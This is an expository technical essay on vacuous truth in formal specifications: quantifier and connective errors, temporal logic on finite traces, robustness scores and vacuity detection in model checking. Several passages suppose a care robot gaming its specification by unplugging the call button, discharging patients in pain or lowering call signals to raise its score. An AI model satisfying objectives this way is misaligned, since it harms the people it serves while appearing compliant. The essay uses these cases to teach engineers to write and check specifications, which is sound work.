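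Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, dealt with a small, concrete case of this kind. They imagined a software agent that must bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. A natural protective rule would be "every file is on tape", or ∀f(file(f) → taped(f)). Unfortunately, deleting the files that aren't on tape satisfies it. Their constraint, with shortened names, is

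dont-disturb(taped(f) ∨ file(f))

where an unbound variable like f means "for all f". The natural rule amounts to "taped(f) or *not* file(f)", so the two differ by one negation. In Weld and Etzioni's version, anything not on tape must still be a file, and deletion breaks the constraint instead of satisfying it.

Their planner applies the constraint to every action it considers. Deleting paper.tex, for example, would make file(paper.tex) false. If the paper isn't on tape, this violates the constraint, so the planner either adds a step that copies the paper to tape or rejects the deletion and looks for another way to free the space. Weld and Etzioni presented the constraint as a way to prevent harm and weren't writing about vacuous truth, but their choice of connective removes the reward for emptying the domain.

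### Testing the repairs

Suppose a ward has ten patients in the morning, three of them in pain. The plain rule is that every current patient is comfortable. There are three obvious ways to strengthen or replace it:

- add an existence clause, so that there must also be at least one patient
- fix the domain, so that everyone who was a patient this morning must be comfortable
- use a count, so that at least ten patients must be comfortable

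Here is what each rule accepts by evening. The home wants only the first outcome, and bold marks a wrong verdict.

| What the robot does | Plain rule | Existence clause | Morning list | Count of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all three | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Sends everyone away | **accepts** | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Sends away the three in pain | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
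| Replaces those three with healthy people | **accepts** | **accepts** | rejects | **accepts** |
| Treats all three, then neglects a new arrival | rejects | rejects | **accepts** | **accepts** |

The existence clause is the most popular repair and the weakest one here, because a single comfortable patient satisfies it. *The Allsome Quantifier ∀∃* (Wheeler, 2018) proposes building the clause into the notation. The "allsome" formula ∀∃x(φ → ψ) means ∀x(φ → ψ) together with ∃x φ. "All Martians are green" and "all Martians are not green" then can't both be true, which Wheeler has proved in the proof system Metamath.

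The existence clause is easy to attach to the wrong set. In an earlier version of Wheeler's notation, "among Martians, all tall ones are green" required only that some Martian exist. If there were Martians but no tall ones, the statement was still vacuously true, which was the problem the notation was supposed to solve. The current version requires a tall Martian. In *Existential Import Today*, Corcoran and Masoud (2014) proved that such a clause is redundant exactly when ∃x S is a logical truth, because only then does ∀x(S → P) imply ∃x(S ∧ P). "There is a patient" is not a logical truth, so a ward rule needs the clause stated explicitly.

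For a preference, however, attaching the clause to the right set can be worse than leaving it out. The allsome version of "every patient in pain gets medicine" also requires that some patient be in pain. That is a sensible check on a test run, since a run without pain doesn't test the rule. It is a perverse goal, because a robot on a ward where no one is in pain could satisfy it only by hurting someone. Wheeler also reports Yannick Moy's objection that automatic provers are bad at finding the example needed to prove an existence claim, but expects provers to improve.

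The clause works well in access control, where a failed condition just means the request doesn't go through. *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service AWS, describes a condition called ForAllValues. One sample policy lets users delete only the tags "environment" and "cost-center", by requiring every tag named in the request to be on that list. A request that names no tags also meets this requirement. AWS warns that a permission written this way can allow too much and advises adding a check that the tags exist. The matching condition for "some", ForAnyValue, carries a risk too. It is false when there are no tags, so a *prohibition* that relies on it doesn't apply to a request without tags.

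A fixed list works better against a robot that sends people away, but its success depends on what the rule requires for the people listed. If the rule requires only that nobody on the morning list be in pain, Smart's ruler satisfies it, because the dead are not in pain. The rule has to require something that only a living person can have, as "comfortable" does in the table. Weld and Etzioni's constraint is similar, since it requires an unsaved file to remain a file.

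Weld and Etzioni also protect only what is already true at the start. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in the initial state is still true after each step. If C is "Gore's files are read-protected" and one of them is already readable, the agent needn't protect that one. An unsaved file that appears after the start also gets no protection. This matters little in their setting, where only the agent causes change, but on a hospital ward it would leave patients who arrive later unprotected.

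No two dont-disturb constraints can conflict, because doing nothing satisfies them all. The paper that defines them offers dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) as a legal way to forbid any change to P, but under its own definition this constraint forbids nothing. No instance of P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is true at the start, so there is nothing to preserve, and the constraint is vacuously satisfied. Two separate constraints, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x), would forbid any change to P.

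A count fails when the robot can substitute one person for another, and ethics has a parallel problem. Smart suggested that ordinary utilitarians could condemn the ruler for the happiness that the weapon destroys. Knutsson (2019) replies that including happiness in the total doesn't protect anyone in particular, since traditional utilitarianism would approve of killing everybody if the agent could replace them with slightly happier beings. Knutsson concludes that such arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. A total or a head count doesn't specify who is comfortable, so a care home that cares about its present patients has to name them.

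Requiring both the plain rule and the morning list gives the right result in all five rows. It still misses a patient who arrives in pain at noon and leaves in pain at three, because that patient is neither on the list nor on the ward by evening. We could cover this case by requiring comfort for everyone who has been a patient at any time today, a set that only grows. But the robot could then avoid violations by turning people away. It would also have a reason to detain recovered patients, since a headache at home would now violate the rule. So the home needs separate rules about admission and discharge, whichever quantifier we choose.

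### One preference or many

So far each formula has been either true or false. A planner that weighs preferences also needs a measure of how badly a plan fails, and that measure depends on whether the quantifier is inside or outside the preference.

PDDL is the standard language for describing problems in planning competitions. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended it with preferences, which a plan may violate at a price. For a warehouse with ten crates, an engineer could write either of these:

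- (preference tidy (forall (?c - crate) (in-place ?c)))
- (forall (?c - crate) (preference tidy (in-place ?c)))

The first is a single preference, which a plan violates once if any crate is out of place. The second creates ten preferences that share a name, and the planner counts each violation. If three crates are out of place, the first gives one violation and the second gives three. Suppose each violation carries a penalty of 5 and moving a crate uses 2 units of fuel.

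| Crates moved | Total cost, one preference | Total cost, ten preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 15 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | **6** |

Under the single preference, the optimal plan leaves all three crates where they are. Knocking the other seven out of place would add no penalty. Raising the penalty to 20 makes the planner move all three if it can. But if one is stuck, moving the other two uses fuel without reducing the penalty, so the planner leaves them. The ten preferences don't have this problem.

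The single preference is right when the value is all or nothing. If a lorry can't leave until the whole shipment is ready, moving only some of the crates wastes fuel, but the version with ten preferences still rewards it.

Gerevini and Long allow a preference only under "and" and "forall". This restriction is useful because a plan may violate a preference and still be valid, so a preference always counts as true when checking validity. Without the restriction, a hard goal of the form "there is a crate such that (preference ...)" would require only that a crate exist. The restriction also rules out "if the resident calls, then (preference help)", and the 2006 paper lists conditional preferences among possible extensions.

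Moving the quantifier outside the preference can count one violation several times. One of Gerevini and Long's sample preferences is that two trucks should never be at the same market together. It quantifies over the market and both trucks outside the preference, so if trucks A and B meet, the plan violates the preference once for A and B and again for B and A. If three trucks meet, there are six violations. The sample gives each violation a weight of 2, so a meeting of two trucks adds 4 to the penalty, which an engineer choosing weights could easily overlook.

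Violations of preferences attached to actions are counted in yet another unit, the number of times the action is performed in violation. In the same set of examples, a truck should drive away from a market only if it leaves no purchased goods behind. The "forall" over goods is inside this preference, so abandoning five kinds of goods in one drive incurs the same penalty as abandoning one. But the planner counts a new violation each time a truck drives away and leaves goods behind. It therefore tries to reduce the number of bad departures, not the amount of goods left behind.

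### Idle variables and missing guards

The remaining mistakes look like type errors. A guard, such as nurse(x), is the part of a formula that restricts a variable to the intended kind of thing.

| Wish | Faulty formula | Correct formula | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident has eaten | ∀x ate(x) | ∀x(resident(x) → ate(x)) | The residents have eaten and a nurse hasn't |
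| Some nurse is awake | ∃x awake(x) | ∃x(nurse(x) ∧ awake(x)) | Only a resident is awake |
| A nurse has checked every resident | ∀r(resident(r) → ∃n(nurse(n) ∧ checked(r))) | ∀r(resident(r) → ∃n(nurse(n) ∧ checked-by(r, n))) | A visitor checked everyone while the nurse slept |
| Every resident has a nurse who helps them | ∀x(resident(x) → ∃x(nurse(x) ∧ helps(x, x))) | ∀x(resident(x) → ∃y(nurse(y) ∧ helps(y, x))) | A nurse bandages her own hand and helps nobody else |

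A missing guard makes a "for all" too strict and a "there exists" too lax. On the floor with three people, ∀x awake(x) is true in 8 situations, while "every nurse is awake" is true in 27. The formula ∃x awake(x) is true in 56 situations, while "some nurse is awake" is true in 37. As with the wrong connective, the faulty ∃ formula is the one that a robot can satisfy without anyone noticing the mistake.

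In the third row, the variable n appears only in its own guard. The formula requires that a nurse exist and that somebody or something check each resident, but it doesn't require the nurse to do the checking. In the last row, the inner ∃x reuses the name x, so "helps(x, x)" means that a nurse helps herself and no longer refers to the resident. A program that examines only the formula can flag a reused name or a variable that appears only in its guard. A missing guard is harder to flag because some rules are meant to apply to everything.

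Weld and Etzioni's file constraint has no guard restricting f to files, so it also covers printers and users. If ∀f(taped(f) ∨ file(f)) were an ordinary rule that had to hold at all times, it would be false from the start, since a printer is neither on tape nor a file. The missing guard does no harm under dont-disturb, because the constraint protects only what is true initially.

A formula can also include a guard that excludes nothing. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, whenever a truck is carrying a certain perishable good, the good should reach a depot within 2,390 time units. The formula's condition is that the amount on the truck is at least 0, which is also true of an empty truck. The mistake makes no difference here, because the formula's "then" part requires the amount to be 0 within the time limit, and an empty truck meets that requirement at once. If the "then" part had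 required the driver to phone the depot, drivers of empty trucks would have had to phone too.

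## Mistakes with "always", "eventually" and deadlines

The operators G and F quantify over the moments of a trace, so an engineer can choose the wrong connective, order or domain for them too. The care home wants G(call → F help). If a trace has three moments, and each may contain a call, help, both or neither, there are 64 possible traces. This formula rules out 21 of them.

| Faulty formula | Rules out | A telling trace | Verdict | Reason |
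|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(call → help) | 1 | –, call, – | true | One moment without a call is enough |
| call → F help | 4 | –, call, – | true | Without G, only a call at the first moment counts |
| G(call → help) | 37 | call, –, help | false | Help has to come at the very moment of the call |
| G(call ∧ F help) | 60 | –, call, help | false | The resident has to call at every moment |

F(call → help) repeats the mistake of using → with "some". It is false only if every moment has a call without help. A missing G was the most common error when Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English into LTL. The two strict formulas are easier to notice, but G(call → help) can still cause harm, because a robot can guarantee it only by helping at every moment when a call could come or by preventing calls.

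### One visit for many calls

The correct formula still lets one visit answer several calls, however late it comes. It is true on the trace call, call, call, help because the visit comes after all three calls. If a resident pressed the button every hour from midnight, a robot that arrived at seven would satisfy the formula. Adding a deadline, as in G(call → F[0,10] help), requires help within ten minutes of each call, so one visit covers only the calls of the preceding ten minutes. That is reasonable if they all came from one resident. But if "call" stands for any button in the building, a visit to Ana can also count as a response to Ben's call, so the engineer needs a separate formula for each resident.

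A stricter template, "alternate response", requires help before the next call:

G(call → X(¬call U help))

*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) examines a list of templates for business processes that includes this formula. The organisation controls both steps in a business process, but in the care home the resident controls the button. If an anxious resident presses it twice in a minute, the formula is false however the robot responds. A robot that can reach the plug could prevent this by pulling it out after the first call.

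### "Again and again", "from then on" and "until"

Suppose the home wants the robot to be available, and "ready" is true whenever it is. GF ready means that for every moment, there exists a moment at or after it when the robot is ready. FG ready means that there exists a moment from which the robot is always ready. A robot that forever alternates between charging and being ready satisfies GF ready but not FG ready. As with nurses and patients, the formula with "there exists" on the outside is stronger. Neither formula limits how long the home may have to wait, since GF ready allows gaps of a year and FG ready allows the robot to be unavailable for the first ten years.

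The weak "until", written W, doesn't require its right-hand side to happen, but U does. Suppose the instruction is "don't lift the resident until a nurse confirms". If there is no lift and no confirmation all night, ¬lift U confirm is false, so a robot following it would have to get a nurse to confirm a lift that nobody needs. The correct formula is ¬lift W confirm. But for "stay with the resident until you have fetched a nurse", W would let the robot stay by the bed forever without fetching anyone. The engineer has to decide whether the robot has a duty to bring about the event on the right.

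Both forms also stop applying after the first confirmation. The trace confirm, lift, –, lift satisfies them, although the nurse confirmed only once.

People who want "the alarm sounds for a while and then stops" sometimes write G(alarm) U ¬alarm. If the alarm is on now, this formula requires the alarm to stay on forever and also to stop. Greenman and colleagues therefore call such a formula unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever the alarm is off at the start, even if the alarm never sounds.

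### Help after the shift, and ready-made patterns

The home may care only about what happens before the night shift ends. On the trace –, call, end, help, the formula G(call → F help) is true although the help came too late. Changing the condition to "night ∧ call" restricts which calls count but still doesn't restrict when help must come. A formula that does both is

F end → ((call → (¬end U (help ∧ ¬end))) U end)

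In words, if the shift ends at some point, then every call before the end gets help before the end.

Few people would write this correctly at the first attempt. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) provides a catalogue of such formulas to copy. The user picks a pattern, such as "response" for calls and help, and a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern must hold. The scope can be the whole run or the part before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another. The three researchers later studied more than 600 specifications and found that over 94% fitted one of the patterns. Over 70% were either "always p" or a response.

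A scope adds a condition that may also never come true. The formula above begins with "F end →", so if the shift never officially ends, every call can go unanswered. A robot that keeps the shift log could cause this by never logging the end of the shift. Similarly, "between bedtime and breakfast" requires nothing if breakfast never comes, whereas "after bedtime until breakfast" still applies, although the two sound alike in English. Over a whole run, the response pattern is G(call → F help), so a night without calls or a single visit after many calls also satisfies it.

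Patterns can also go wrong when the engineer confuses a state with an event. Suppose "call" means that a lamp is on. If the lamp comes on, the robot helps only at the second moment, and the lamp stays on through the third, then G(call → F help) is false, because the lamp is still on at the third moment and no help comes then or later. The engineer meant the moment when the lamp comes on, which is ¬call ∧ X call. *Events in Property Patterns* extends the catalogue to such changes of value. This formula misses a lamp that is already on at the start, which is why the FRET requirement about lost tracking needed a separate half for the first moment.

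### When the trace ends

Some formulas change meaning when a simulated night stops after a fixed number of steps. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that on a finite trace GF p and FG p both mean only that p holds at the last moment. If p means "the robot is ready", then a robot that is ready all night but stops being ready when it docks at the last moment fails both formulas, while one that is ready only at the last moment satisfies both.

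The last moment of a finite trace has no next moment, so we have to define what the operator X ("next") means there. Strong "next" is false at the last moment and weak "next" is true, whatever formula follows the operator. With strong "next", "always, at the next moment, ready" is therefore false on every finite trace. With weak "next", "eventually, at the next moment, help" is true on every finite trace, because it is satisfied at the last moment. If we instead treat the last state as repeating forever, X help is true at the last moment exactly when the robot is helping then.

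De Giacomo and colleagues tested whether 18 process templates, many inspired by the Dwyer catalogue, keep their meaning on finite traces. A template passes if its truth doesn't change when the trace is followed by an endless stretch in which nothing happens. They report that all but one pass. The exception forbids one step directly after another, such as a lift directly after a meal. Its simplified form is G(meal → X ¬lift). With the strong "next", this formula also forbids a day that ends with a meal, which the weak "next" allows.

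By the paper's own definitions, however, "alternate precedence" as printed has the same fault. That template would require a new confirmation for each lift:

(¬lift W confirm) ∧ G(lift → X(¬lift W confirm))

On the trace "confirm, lift", the strong "next" is false at the last moment, so a properly confirmed lift breaks the rule. The rule would hold if an uneventful stretch followed the lift.

De Giacomo and colleagues also give a set of formulas that makes sense only on infinite traces. Read it as a patrol:

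- the robot visits the east wing at some point
- after every visit to the east wing it visits the west wing
- after every visit to the west wing it visits the east wing
- it is never in both at once

On an infinite trace, the robot can go back and forth between the wings forever. On a finite trace, its last visit to a wing requires another visit afterward, which never happens, so a planner finds no plan. If the engineer then deletes the first line, a finite trace satisfies the rest only if the robot visits neither wing.

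A short horizon can cause the same problem for the care robot. Suppose the robot waits at its dock, five steps from the resident, and the simulated night lasts 20 steps. It can't answer a call made after step 15 in time. If the night lasts only four steps, it can't answer any call, and G(call → F help) holds only when nobody calls. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* derives the same result, that a clause whose required response is impossible reduces to a ban on its condition. An engineer who shortens the simulation to save computing time may therefore make unplugging the button the only way to guarantee the formula.

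A deadline's time window can also extend past the end of a recording. The usual definition for finite recordings, which *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) follows, cuts the window off where the recording stops. Suppose a recording lasts 30 minutes and a patient gets medicine at minute 25. "The patient is awake from 10 to 20 minutes later" is vacuously true because the whole window falls after the recording stops, and "A nurse checks the patient between 10 and 20 minutes later" is false for the same reason.

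### Scores for partial success

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to measured quantities, such as speed, and gives each formula a score. A positive score means that the formula is true and a negative one that it is false, with the size showing by how much. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out the standard rules:

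- v ≥ c scores v − c
- ¬a scores minus the score of a
- a ∧ b takes the lower of the two scores, and a ∨ b the higher

G then takes the lowest score over its moments, and F takes the highest. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this way of scoring as the most common in testing and monitoring. Since a → b means "not a, or b", the score of a → b is max(−score(a), score(b)).

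For a vehicle with the rule "if speed exceeds 30, distance exceeds 10", the robustness score is the larger of 30 − speed and distance − 10.

| Speed | Distance | 30 − speed | Distance − 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 35 | 12 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| 35 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

At speed 10 and distance 0, the score of 20 comes entirely from the condition being false. Increasing the distance slightly doesn't change the score, but each unit reduction in speed adds one point, so an optimizer that starts there reduces the speed. A stopped vehicle touching the one in front scores 30, while a vehicle moving at speed 35 with a legal distance of 12 scores 2.

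Braking may be an acceptable way to avoid this condition, but the same arithmetic applies to requests for help. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a request counts when its signal reaches 4, and a response signal must then reach 4 within two time units. The requests peak at 5 and the responses at 1. We would expect a score of −3, because the responses fall 3 short, but the standard score is −1, because lowering the requests by 1 would stop them from counting. A care robot that tries to raise this score gains more per unit from turning down the call bell than from helping.

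Test generators instead look for inputs that push the score below zero. Ferrère and colleagues tested an engine model against a rule about the air-to-fuel ratio after the driver presses the pedal by more than 10 degrees. Expressing the angle in revolutions changed the threshold to 0.028 but didn't change the rule's meaning. However, the score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 runs, because the moments when the pedal was at rest determined it, however hard the driver pressed at other times. With a score based only on the engine's output, the generator found a violation after 88 runs.

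*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) notes that rewriting a formula can also change its score. Suppose the rule also requires a distance of 2 at low speed. We can write it as "(fast and over 10) or (slow and over 2)", or as "(if fast, over 10) and (if slow, over 2)". The two are logically equivalent, but at speed 29 and distance 25 the first scores 1 and the second scores 15.

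Eddeland and colleagues propose multiplying the condition's score by a constant. With a factor of 10, the vehicle at speed 10 and distance 0 scores 200, so a test generator, which lowers the score, has a strong incentive to raise the speed past 30 before it tries to close the gap. The factor is harmful for a controller, which *raises* the score, because each unit of braking now adds ten points. As Ferrère and colleagues describe it, the method in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) first searches for an input that makes the condition true, and then for a continuation that violates the "then" part.

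A tester can also flag runs that pass only because the condition was false whenever it could matter. *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes a method for detecting these runs. For G[0,5](call → F[0,10] help), only calls in the first five minutes matter, so the method flags a test whose only call comes at minute eight.

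Ferrère and colleagues replace the single score with two. The engineer declares which signals are inputs and which are outputs. "Output robustness" then measures how far the outputs could change before the verdict flips, with the inputs fixed. "Input vacuity" measures how far the inputs could change while the verdict stays the same regardless of the outputs. If speed is an input, the vehicle at speed 10 and distance 0 has an output robustness of infinity and an input vacuity of 20, which marks the pass as vacuous. At speed 35 and distance 0, its output robustness is −10, the actual shortfall in distance, and its input vacuity is 0.

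This pair suits diagnosis better than control. A robot that maximised output robustness would get an infinite score on any night without calls. The method also relies on the engineer declaring "call" an input, which is only partly true if the robot can reach the plug.

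## Checking whether each part of a formula matters

An engineer who suspects that G(call → F help) holds only because nobody calls can check a second formula, EF call. E means "on some trace", so EF call is true if a call occurs on at least one trace of the model. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described this kind of vacuous truth in 1994, while verifying a microprocessor, and called it antecedent failure. Nine years later, Armoni, Fix and colleagues reported in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that industry still usually relied on hand-written checks like EF call.

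To write such a check, an engineer has to guess which part of the formula might be dead. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, automated the search in 1997. They started from two definitions:

- A part of a formula affects the formula in a model if replacing that part by some other formula changes the verdict.
- A formula that holds in a model is vacuous there if at least one of its parts doesn't affect it.

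Suppose the model of the care home has no call button. Then G(call → F help) holds, but it would also hold with "music" or anything else in place of "help", so "help" makes no difference to the result.

### One replacement is enough

A program can't try every replacement for "help" because there are infinitely many, but it only has to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy.

To find that replacement, we need to know the part's polarity. For most operators, including ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U, making an operand easier to satisfy makes the whole easier to satisfy or leaves it unchanged. Negation reverses this. A part has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if the number is odd. Making a positive part easier to satisfy can never make the whole formula harder to satisfy, and making a negative part easier can never make the whole formula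 easier. Since a → b means "not a, or b", an antecedent is under one hidden negation. In G(call → F help), "call" is therefore negative and "help" is positive.

No formula is harder to satisfy than "false", so replacing a positive part with "false" gives a formula that implies every other formula we could get by replacing that part. If the model satisfies this version, it satisfies all the others, and the part is idle. If it doesn't, replacing the part with "false" changes the verdict, so the part matters. For a negative part, the same argument works with "true". In both cases, the resulting formula is called a strengthening mutant.

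The program can also skip the larger parts and check only the smallest ones, which are the individual mentions of facts such as "call" and "help". If all of these matter, every larger part does too. For example, if "F help" were idle, "help" would be idle too, because changing "help" is one way of changing "F help".

The whole method then has three steps:

1. Check the formula itself. If it fails, stop and study the counterexample.
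2. For each smallest part, check the strengthening mutant.
3. If a mutant holds, report its part as idle. If it fails, keep the counterexample, which has a use of its own.

This takes one check for the formula and one more for each smallest part.

### The care robot's two mutants

In the notation of most papers on vacuity, the care robot's formula is AG(call → AF help), where A means "on every trace". The formula has two mutants.

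Replacing "help" with "false" gives AG(call → AF false). Since "false" never holds, AF false is false. "call → false" is equivalent to ¬call, so the mutant simplifies to AG ¬call, "nobody ever calls". Replacing "call" with "true" gives AG AF help, which means that help comes infinitely often on every trace, whether or not anyone calls.

All five robots below satisfy the original formula.

| What happens in the home | AG ¬call | AG AF help | Idle part |
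|---|---|---|---|
| The robot answers calls and otherwise stays docked | false | false | none |
| The model has no button, and the robot stays docked | true | false | help |
| The robot visits every hour and ignores the button | false | true | call |
| The robot unplugs the button before anyone can call | true | false | help |
| The robot answers the first call, then unplugs the button | false | false | none |

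The check detects the robot that immediately unplugs the button, but only if the engineer runs it on the home and the robot's policy together.

The vacuity check misses the robot in the last row. A single call on a single trace is enough to make AG ¬call false, and this robot permits one. The stricter formula AG EF call catches it. This formula means that a call is still possible later from every moment of every trace. Once the button is unplugged, no later call is possible, so the formula is false. The vacuity check can't produce this formula because it only removes parts of what the engineer has already written.

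### Interesting witnesses

When a mutant fails, the part of the formula it changed matters, and the model checker returns a counterexample. A counterexample to AG ¬call must contain a call. Since the original formula holds on every trace, help must follow that call, so the engineer sees a trace such as "–, call, –, help". Beer and colleagues named such a trace an interesting witness because it satisfies the formula in a way that exercises the part under examination.

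Checking the mutant AG ¬call produces a better trace than checking the negation of the original formula, because only a trace that contains a call can refute the mutant. The negation would be true only if every trace contained a call after which help never comes. Any trace that satisfies the original formula refutes it, including a night on which nobody calls. The model checker could therefore return "–, –, –" every time, and the engineer would learn nothing about calls.

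For the care robot, one trace can show that both parts matter. On "call, help, –", with the last state repeating forever, there is a call and help eventually stops coming, so both mutants are false. Some formulas have no such trace, such as "docked ∨ charging" evaluated at the start of the night. If the robot starts docked and not charging, "charging" is idle on that trace. If it starts both docked and charging, each part is idle by itself. Fisman and colleagues use a formula of this shape to show that a system with one trace may have to satisfy a formula vacuously when a system with several traces does not. An engineer may therefore have to read one witness for each part.

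### What the checks found

The 20% figure for trivially valid formulas, quoted near the start, comes from the IBM group. They also reported that examining the interesting witness revealed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that passed non-vacuously. So if 100 formulas passed, roughly 20 would be vacuous and about 8 others would be wrong. The program detects the vacuous formulas automatically, but finding the other 8 requires someone who knows what the design should do to read the witnesses.

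Armoni and colleagues describe a similar experience at Intel. Processor designs were too large to check whole, so engineers cut parts away and added assumptions about the rest. Vacuity checks were most useful when these changes had removed something important. In one case, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at "false", so a formula that depended on it passed vacuously.

That case also shows a drawback of checking only the smallest parts. Replacing a large part of the formula gave a short mutant that made the mistake easy to see, but replacing one small signal inside that part gave a mutant that was much harder to read. Armoni and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the largest parts and working down, which at worst roughly doubles the number of checks.

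The extra checks can be slow. For one of seven Intel properties, checking the formula took 1,936 seconds and checking its five mutants took 2,051. For another, the formula took 611 seconds and its four mutants took 16,132. Since engineers hope that mutants will fail, it makes sense to check them with a tool that is good at finding failures. A model checker that searches for short counterexamples refuted those same four mutants in 25 seconds.

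*Timed vacuity* notes that most industrial model-checking tools now include vacuity checking. It extends the check to deadlines, so that a tool can also report when the system would have met a tighter deadline. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a program verification tool, says that vacuity in real projects often comes from a combination of requirements. In the care home, an engineer might assume that residents call only when awake, that they are awake only by day, and that the model covers only the night. Together these assumptions rule out every call, though each looks harmless on its own.

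### Reports that nobody needs

The IBM method covered a limited class of formulas and tested only some of their parts. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* extended it to CTL*, a logic that combines A and E freely with the temporal operators, and required every part of a formula to matter.

This stricter standard produces more reports, including some that users don't want. The robot that visits every hour gets a report because "call" doesn't affect whether it satisfies the formula. That report is valuable if the home wanted a robot that responds to its residents, but if the home only wanted nobody to wait more than an hour, the robot is doing better than the formula requires and there is nothing to fix. Armoni and colleagues, who test even more parts, let users decide which reports to ignore.

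*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) argues that users might wait a long time for results of no interest, because some definitions of vacuity are slow to check and engineers didn't regard every vacuity as a problem. The paper proposes a narrower test, temporal antecedent failure, which covers conditions that never come true, including those spread out over time, as in "if the resident calls and a nurse then confirms, the robot lifts". The home without a button fails this test and the robot on hourly rounds passes it.

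In their experience, temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the formula. Detecting it adds negligible running time, because the tool can use the automaton it has already built for the original formula. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) had made a related criticism, that the usual definitions of vacuity were too broad, and tied vacuity to the justification a model checker gives for its verdict.

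I think the narrower test is the better default, but "always" reflects the systems these engineers worked on. A chip designer who writes a rule about requests expects requests to arrive. The narrower test would report the robot that always moves slowly and so never triggers the two-metre rule, although nothing is wrong with it. It also would not report a robot that ignores the button, though some homes would want that report.

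### Facts mentioned more than once

The proof that one replacement is enough assumes that each part has a single polarity. That assumption fails when the same fact appears on both sides of an implication and we replace all its mentions together.

Armoni and colleagues use a formula of the form G(ready → ready), which is a tautology, so the value of "ready" makes no difference. Yet under the method above, both mentions of "ready" count as mattering. Replacing the first with "true" gives G ready, and replacing the second with "false" gives G ¬ready. A robot that is sometimes ready and sometimes not violates both of these formulas.

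Replacing both mentions of a part with the same constant can miss that the part matters. For example, "docked → X docked" means that if the robot is docked now, it is docked at the next moment. The formula is true whether we replace both mentions of "docked" with "true" or both with "false". But it is false if we replace them with a fact that is true now and false at the next moment, so "docked" does matter.

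The fix is to replace every occurrence of the part with a new variable x, which can be true at any set of moments. The part doesn't matter if the formula holds for every choice of those moments. A program can check this by adding x to the model, letting it change freely at each step, and checking the new formula once.

Armoni and colleagues give a reason to let x be true at arbitrary moments, rather than consider only replacement by other formulas, as the IBM definition does. Suppose the model contains only a robot that stays docked forever. Every formula about this robot is either true at all moments or false at all moments, so no replacement can make "docked → X docked" false, and "docked" counts as idle under the IBM definition. Now add a corridor lamp that starts on and then goes off. Replacing "docked" with "lamp" makes the formula false, so "docked" now matters. The lamp has nothing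 to do with the robot, so adding it shouldn't change the result, and under the definition with arbitrary moments it doesn't.

Armoni and colleagues still recommend checking each mention separately as well. The formula "ready ∧ G(call → ready)" requires the robot to be ready at the start and at every call. If the model has no calls, the second "ready" doesn't affect whether the formula holds, but replacing both mentions together hides this because the first one does.

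### Several idle parts at once

Suppose the rule is AG(call → (robot ∨ nurse)), "whenever there is a call, the robot or a nurse is in the room". In one home, both are always there. In another, nobody can call. The single replacements don't tell these homes apart:

| Parts replaced by "false" | Both are there at every call | Nobody can call |
|---|---|---|
| robot | holds | holds |
| nurse | holds | holds |
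| robot and nurse | fails | holds |

In the home with both helpers, either could be absent without breaking the rule, as long as the other is there. In the home without calls, both could be absent at once. In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik call parts of a formula mutually vacuous if they can all be replaced at once without changing whether the formula holds, and argue that a tool should report the largest such sets. The engineer can then tell whether the cause is a spare helper or a broken call button, which need different responses.

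The same check can be applied to formulas that fail. Suppose "docked ∧ AG(call → AF help)" is false because the robot starts in the corridor. The formula stays false even if "help" is replaced with "true". The counterexample contains no information about calls, and an engineer who knows this can avoid wasting time looking for it.

If a formula has n smallest parts, finding every idle set can take up to 3ⁿ model checks, because each part can be left alone, replaced by "true" or replaced by "false". That is 9 checks for two parts and 59,049 for ten. Gurfinkel and Chechik expect a model checker that uses more than two truth values to do much better in practice, because it can track which parts matter in a single run.

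### Traces from tests

Some systems are too large to model-check, and the engineer has only a set of test runs. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman apply the same mutants to these runs. If fifty simulated nights all satisfy both G(call → F help) and G ¬call, the tests have passed vacuously.

This result could mean that no call can ever happen, which Ball and Kupferman call strong vacuity, or that calls are possible but none happened on those fifty nights. They call a vacuous pass on the tests weak vacuity, and the natural response is to add tests before suspecting the system. The same calculation works on runs of a learned policy.

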